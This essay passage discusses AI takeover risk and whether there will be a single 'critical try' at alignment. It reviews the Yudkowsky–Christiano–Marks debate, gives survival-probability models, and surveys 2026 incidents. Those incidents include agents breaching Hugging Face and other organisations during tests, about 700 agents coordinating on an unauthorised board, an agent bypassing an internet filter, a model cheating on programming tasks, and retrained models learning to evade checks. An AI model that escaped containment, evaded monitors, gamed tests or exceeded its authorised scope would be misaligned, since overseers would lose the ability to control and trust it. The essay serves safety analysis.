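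In the correlated cases, the AIs don't need to agree on anything. One might escape from a laboratory and copy itself onto servers in one country while another does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. They might even be fighting each other. The danger depends on how quickly people can contain each AI. Suppose an AI starts grabbing power every 60 days on average, independently of the others, and people lose control if three are at large at once. If containing each AI takes a week, the chance that three or more are at large on a given day is about one in 4,000. If it takes six months, the chance is 58 per cent.

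In practice the cases might not be independent. A war or natural disaster could make humans more vulnerable and so tempt many AIs at once. One AI's attempt could also lead others to try, because they want a share of the gains or expect tighter controls if the first attempt fails. This could happen even if the AIs couldn't communicate, as long as they could see what was happening.

### What the two sides wrote in 2022

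Whichever kind of advantage comes first, people will have to prepare for it using AIs that don't have it. In his 2022 list of lethal difficulties, Yudkowsky was mostly pessimistic about how much people could learn from such AIs. Developers can't let an AI kill people in order to train it not to, so its good behaviour has to carry over from conditions where failure is survivable to conditions where it isn't. He also expected that some problems would not appear until AIs were dangerous.

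He argued that if deception appears about as early as the typical problem of superintelligence, about half of the problems will first appear after AIs have started to deceive their developers. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee them all, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on the real problems.

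In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky switches between claiming that people have to succeed on the first critical try and claiming that they can learn nothing about alignment beforehand. Christiano accepted the first claim but not the second. He wrote that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures to study, as well as standards for understanding the inside of a model that they could not yet meet. He also denied that developers would have to make one drastic leap from weak systems to strong ones, since they can keep training an AI as its abilities gradually increase.

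Christiano thought researchers could study deception before it became dangerous. The order in which problems appear then matters less than it seems to, because failing to solve deception will be fatal anyway, and solving it will let researchers go on to study the rest. This is a good answer if they can tell that they have solved it. If they wrongly believe they have, they will study the remaining problems with an AI that is still hiding things from them.

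Christiano also conceded that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it the way a bridge collapse forces engineers to learn. He thought this made the scientific problem only somewhat harder but the institutional problem vastly harder. Even when useful experiments are available, people may not run them or may ignore the results.

Sam Marks complained in a comment on Christiano's reply that the phrase "first critical try" downplays trial and error. He argued that AIs might try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them.

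### Who misstates whom?

After *Irretrievability* appeared in May 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Yudkowsky published it, collected these passages along with others by Carlsmith and Buck Shlegeris. He thought they all misrepresented the central point to some extent. A defender of Yudkowsky compared Marks to someone who hears a painter ask whether the month's sales will cover the rent and answers that the painter is downplaying how sales help pay it. The comparison relies on the distinction between *something* and *enough* that Yudkowsky drew about Mars Observer.

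Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found the quoted passages reasonable. Another commenter pointed out that nobody in 2022 could have been responding to a 2026 essay. This commenter reread the original list and rated Christiano's summary "25% strawman" and the other three summaries 0 per cent.

Yudkowsky says in the third item of his list that people can learn from weaker systems, so Christiano seems to have exaggerated in suggesting that he thinks they can learn nothing. But a reader who finished the list could easily conclude that Yudkowsky thought the information would be of little use. Marks's word "downplays" seems a fair description of the list's emphasis, though the phrase "first critical try" does not imply that earlier attempts are unimportant.

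Yudkowsky is less fair to his opponents when he accuses people in AI safety of trying hard to mishear a simple idea. Christiano accepted the idea in the same sentence in which he rejected the other claim, and Marks restated it in his own terms in 2026. Marks wrote that each level of AI capability carries some probability of a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover, so there will be critical tries.

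Yudkowsky says that an optimist would have to defend the absurd claim that the change from today's AI to lethal superintelligence will be smaller than the change from testing the Mars Observer probe on Earth to flying it in space. Christiano doesn't need this claim, because he expects many small changes with time to learn between them. But gradual progress doesn't remove every large difference. At some step, an AI becomes able to take over when it wasn't before. Even if its abilities have barely changed, it now has a reason to behave differently if it was waiting for this chance.

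### How much carries over

Greenblatt mainly objected that the dispute is quantitative. People disagree about how much of what they learn from weaker AIs will hold for stronger ones, and he thought nothing in the essay could settle that. Another participant saw the same disagreement in an exchange between Yudkowsky and Shlegeris, who had argued that the later systems might not differ in the ways that matter. Yudkowsky seems to think that a single difference will probably be fatal, so Shlegeris must expect fewer differences or think that each is less dangerous.

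Small disagreements about the risk from each difference can add up to a large disagreement about the whole attempt. Suppose both sides agree on a list of 20 independent differences between the tests and the critical attempt. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, the attempt has an 18 per cent chance of failing, and that rises to 88 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance. The loss of a few space probes is not enough evidence to tell which estimate is closer for AI.

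Marks thinks Yudkowsky leaves out much of what weaker AIs are good for. People can use them to learn how AIs behave, do alignment research and strengthen the world's defences. The research and defences can help even if stronger AIs behave differently from weaker ones. If a weak AI finds the bugs in a country's power grid and people fix them, the grid is harder to attack whatever the next AI is like. Engineers learned from earlier space probes, but couldn't use them to design the next one. Marks expects the value of this preparation to depend on how much time people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. He argues that forecasts will be substantially worse if they leave this preparation out.

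A reader who largely agreed with the essay also wanted it to discuss using AIs for alignment research, and suggested several replies a pessimist could make. AIs might speed up capabilities work far more than alignment work. People might need an aligned and very capable AI before they could trust it to work out how to align others. Or AIs might not become useful enough for alignment research until they were already dangerous, in which case giving them the work would itself be a critical attempt.

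The optimists have evidence from existing systems. In Transformer's article, Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. His colleague Evan Hubinger describes experiments in which researchers deliberately create misaligned models to practise on. But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet, and both Hubinger and Greenblatt expect the serious difficulties to begin with superhuman models. The record is therefore good evidence that people can correct weak systems, but it doesn't settle the two sides' disagreement about strong ones.

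### How many critical attempts?

Greenblatt noted that "the first critical try" could refer to several events, all of which could be critical. One is the first moment when AIs could take over if they all conspired, another is the whole project of handing safety research over to AIs, and a third is the superintelligence that those AIs eventually build.

Kokotajlo expects a series of critical attempts because an aligned generation of AI may still build a misaligned successor. The first generation able to deceive its company and take over probably won't know how to align all future AIs, because making the next generation smarter will be easier than making it safe. He expects the series to end when some generation finds a method that works for all its successors. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI could be capable enough to align the next one easily, but doubts that a data centre full of human-level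 geniuses would be.

Kokotajlo guesses that a single critical attempt, with no handicap except people's usual optimism, would fail about one time in three. The earlier figure of five in nine, or about 56 per cent, is the chance of at least one failure in two such attempts if they fail independently. If both depend on the same method, and the method either works every time or never works, the chance stays at one in three. A shared cause of failure lowers the overall risk here because every attempt has to succeed, whereas it raises the risk with backups because only one of them has to work.

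To allow for this, let *pₙ* be the chance that attempt *n* fails, given that all the earlier ones succeeded. The chance of surviving the whole series is then

(1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)(1 − *p₃*)…

In the long run, this product depends on the sum of the failure chances, *P* = *p₁* + *p₂* + *p₃* + … Since 1 − *p* is never more than *e*⁻*ᵖ*, the chance of survival is never more than *e* raised to the power −*P*. If the sum grows without limit, the chance of survival falls to zero. If no attempt has a failure chance above one half, each 1 − *p* is at least 4⁻*ᵖ*, so the chance of survival is at least 4 raised to the power −*P*, which is above zero whenever the sum is finite.

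The two series mentioned earlier show the difference. If the failure chances are 1/*n*, starting from *n* = 2, the chance of surviving up to *n* = *N* is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (*N* − 1)/*N* = 1/*N*,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. This approaches zero. If the failure chances are 1/*n*² instead, each factor is (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1)/*n*², and the same kind of cancelling leaves (*N* + 1)/(2*N*), which approaches one half. The sum of these failure chances is about 0.645, so the two limits place survival between 41 and 52 per cent.

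| Critical attempts | Always 1/3 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 1/3, 1/6, 1/12, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 10 | 2% | 9% | 55% | 47% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 1% | 50% | 47% |

The commenter who raised this under *Irretrievability* said that the risks must shrink faster than 1/*n*, but that isn't quite enough, since 1/(*n* log *n*) shrinks faster and its sum still grows without limit. In the last column, each attempt is half as risky as the one before. Most of the danger then comes in the first few attempts, so someone who expects people and their AIs to learn that fast should worry most about those.

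People can also keep the sum finite by stopping. Kokotajlo reports that in several war games at his organisation, the AI Futures Project, the players' AIs told their chief executives that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed to slow down. The executives overruled them because they feared their competitors. A game is weak evidence of what real executives would do, but some real executives had to make decisions of this kind in 2026.

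### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

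Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents count as earlier attempts at keeping AI agents within limits, after which people could see the results and change what they did next. The agents at OpenAI were apparently not trying to seize power or waiting for a better moment, so their behaviour is poor evidence about an AI that would do either. But the failure to keep them apart is directly relevant to a coordination advantage, whatever the agents wanted, because Carlsmith's suggestion of cutting off the AIs' means of coordinating works only if they are actually isolated.

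In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes halting outside hacking tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. These summer pauses fit what Kokotajlo had written in the spring, that no company would pause for a year on the brink of an explosion in AI capabilities, though it might pause for a month.

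On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

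The developers could therefore still stop their systems, and they did. This is some evidence against the prediction that companies would always carry on for fear of a competitor. It is less clear how much they corrected the systems. One participant in the discussion of the essay had worried that companies would treat early escapes as a computer security problem and fix only the security. A better filter blocks one escape route, but an agent that looks for escape routes will probably look for another, and a stronger agent is more likely to find one. To correct the agent, its developers would have to change how they train it.

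### Catching the failure and training again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way for developers to make repeated attempts at aligning a model. They would assume that their first attempt may fail, and build many largely independent ways of catching the failure, including reading the model's internal activity, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring the model after its release. When one of these gives a warning, the developers would look for the approximate cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something, and train again. They would repeat this until the warnings stop, or until they have failed so consistently that they need another plan.

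In one small example, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, an earlier Anthropic model, showed that it was cheating on programming tasks. The developers partially fixed this by adjusting its training.

The plan would make an attempt less critical by lowering *q*, here the chance that a misaligned model passes all the checks. The formula for repeated attempts then gives the chance that the model the developers accept is aligned. Suppose *q* is 1 per cent. If half of all training runs produce an aligned model, the accepted model is aligned 99 per cent of the time, after about two runs on average. If only one run in 100 does, the accepted model is aligned only 50 per cent of the time, after about 50 runs. Developers who needed 50 runs should therefore trust the result much less than developers who needed two, even if their checks are equally good.

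Repeated retraining may also favour models that evade the checks, as with the agents retrained after failing tests. Anthropic thinks developers with excellent versions of all the checks might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but a handful of repetitions could be too many for developers with only two or three checks. It suggests asking researchers who know all the checks to build a misaligned model that passes them. If the researchers succeed, the checks need improving, but failure is only weak evidence of safety because they can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

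The company intended the plan for AIs at about the level of human experts. It expects the plan to start failing with AIs that are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because they could get around the checks in ways no human tester had thought of. It hopes that by then AIs from the earlier stage will be doing much of the safety research, so the plan is meant to get through only the first critical attempts in Kokotajlo's series.

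The plan also depends on failures during testing being safe, but in the 2026 incidents the agents broke into other companies' systems during tests, before anybody had finished checking them. If an AI is dangerous enough, testing it is itself a critical attempt, and developers have to contain the AI before they know whether it is aligned.

### Losing control without a takeover

In all of these cases some AI seeks power, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if none does. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AIs can fill these roles better or more cheaply, each company and government has a reason to rely on people a little less, and people lose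 influence as a result. The changes reinforce one another, since those who gain wealth can use it to shape politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. Eventually people may be unable to get their influence back.

Suppose taxes on wages provide 60 per cent of a government's revenue, and that share falls by three percentage points a year as AIs replace workers. A general strike would threaten 60 per cent of revenue at the start, 30 per cent after ten years and none after twenty. No single year makes much difference, but people gradually lose one way to make the government change course.

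This resembles Carlsmith's long-term correlation, but the AIs don't have to seek power and may do exactly what their owners ask. Aligning each AI with its owner would therefore not be enough to prevent it, though AIs that cared about people in general might warn them and help them agree on limits. Without such an agreement, a company that kept its human workers could lose its customers to one that didn't.

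This process has no obvious critical attempt. A company that replaces its accountants can hire accountants again, and a government that passes a useless law to protect jobs can pass another. People can see the results and still change their next decision, so by the earlier test they get many attempts. But each failure may leave them with less money and fewer votes that matter, and nobody knows when it will be too late to try again. People could permanently lose their future after decades of attempts, none of which seemed like the one they had to get right.
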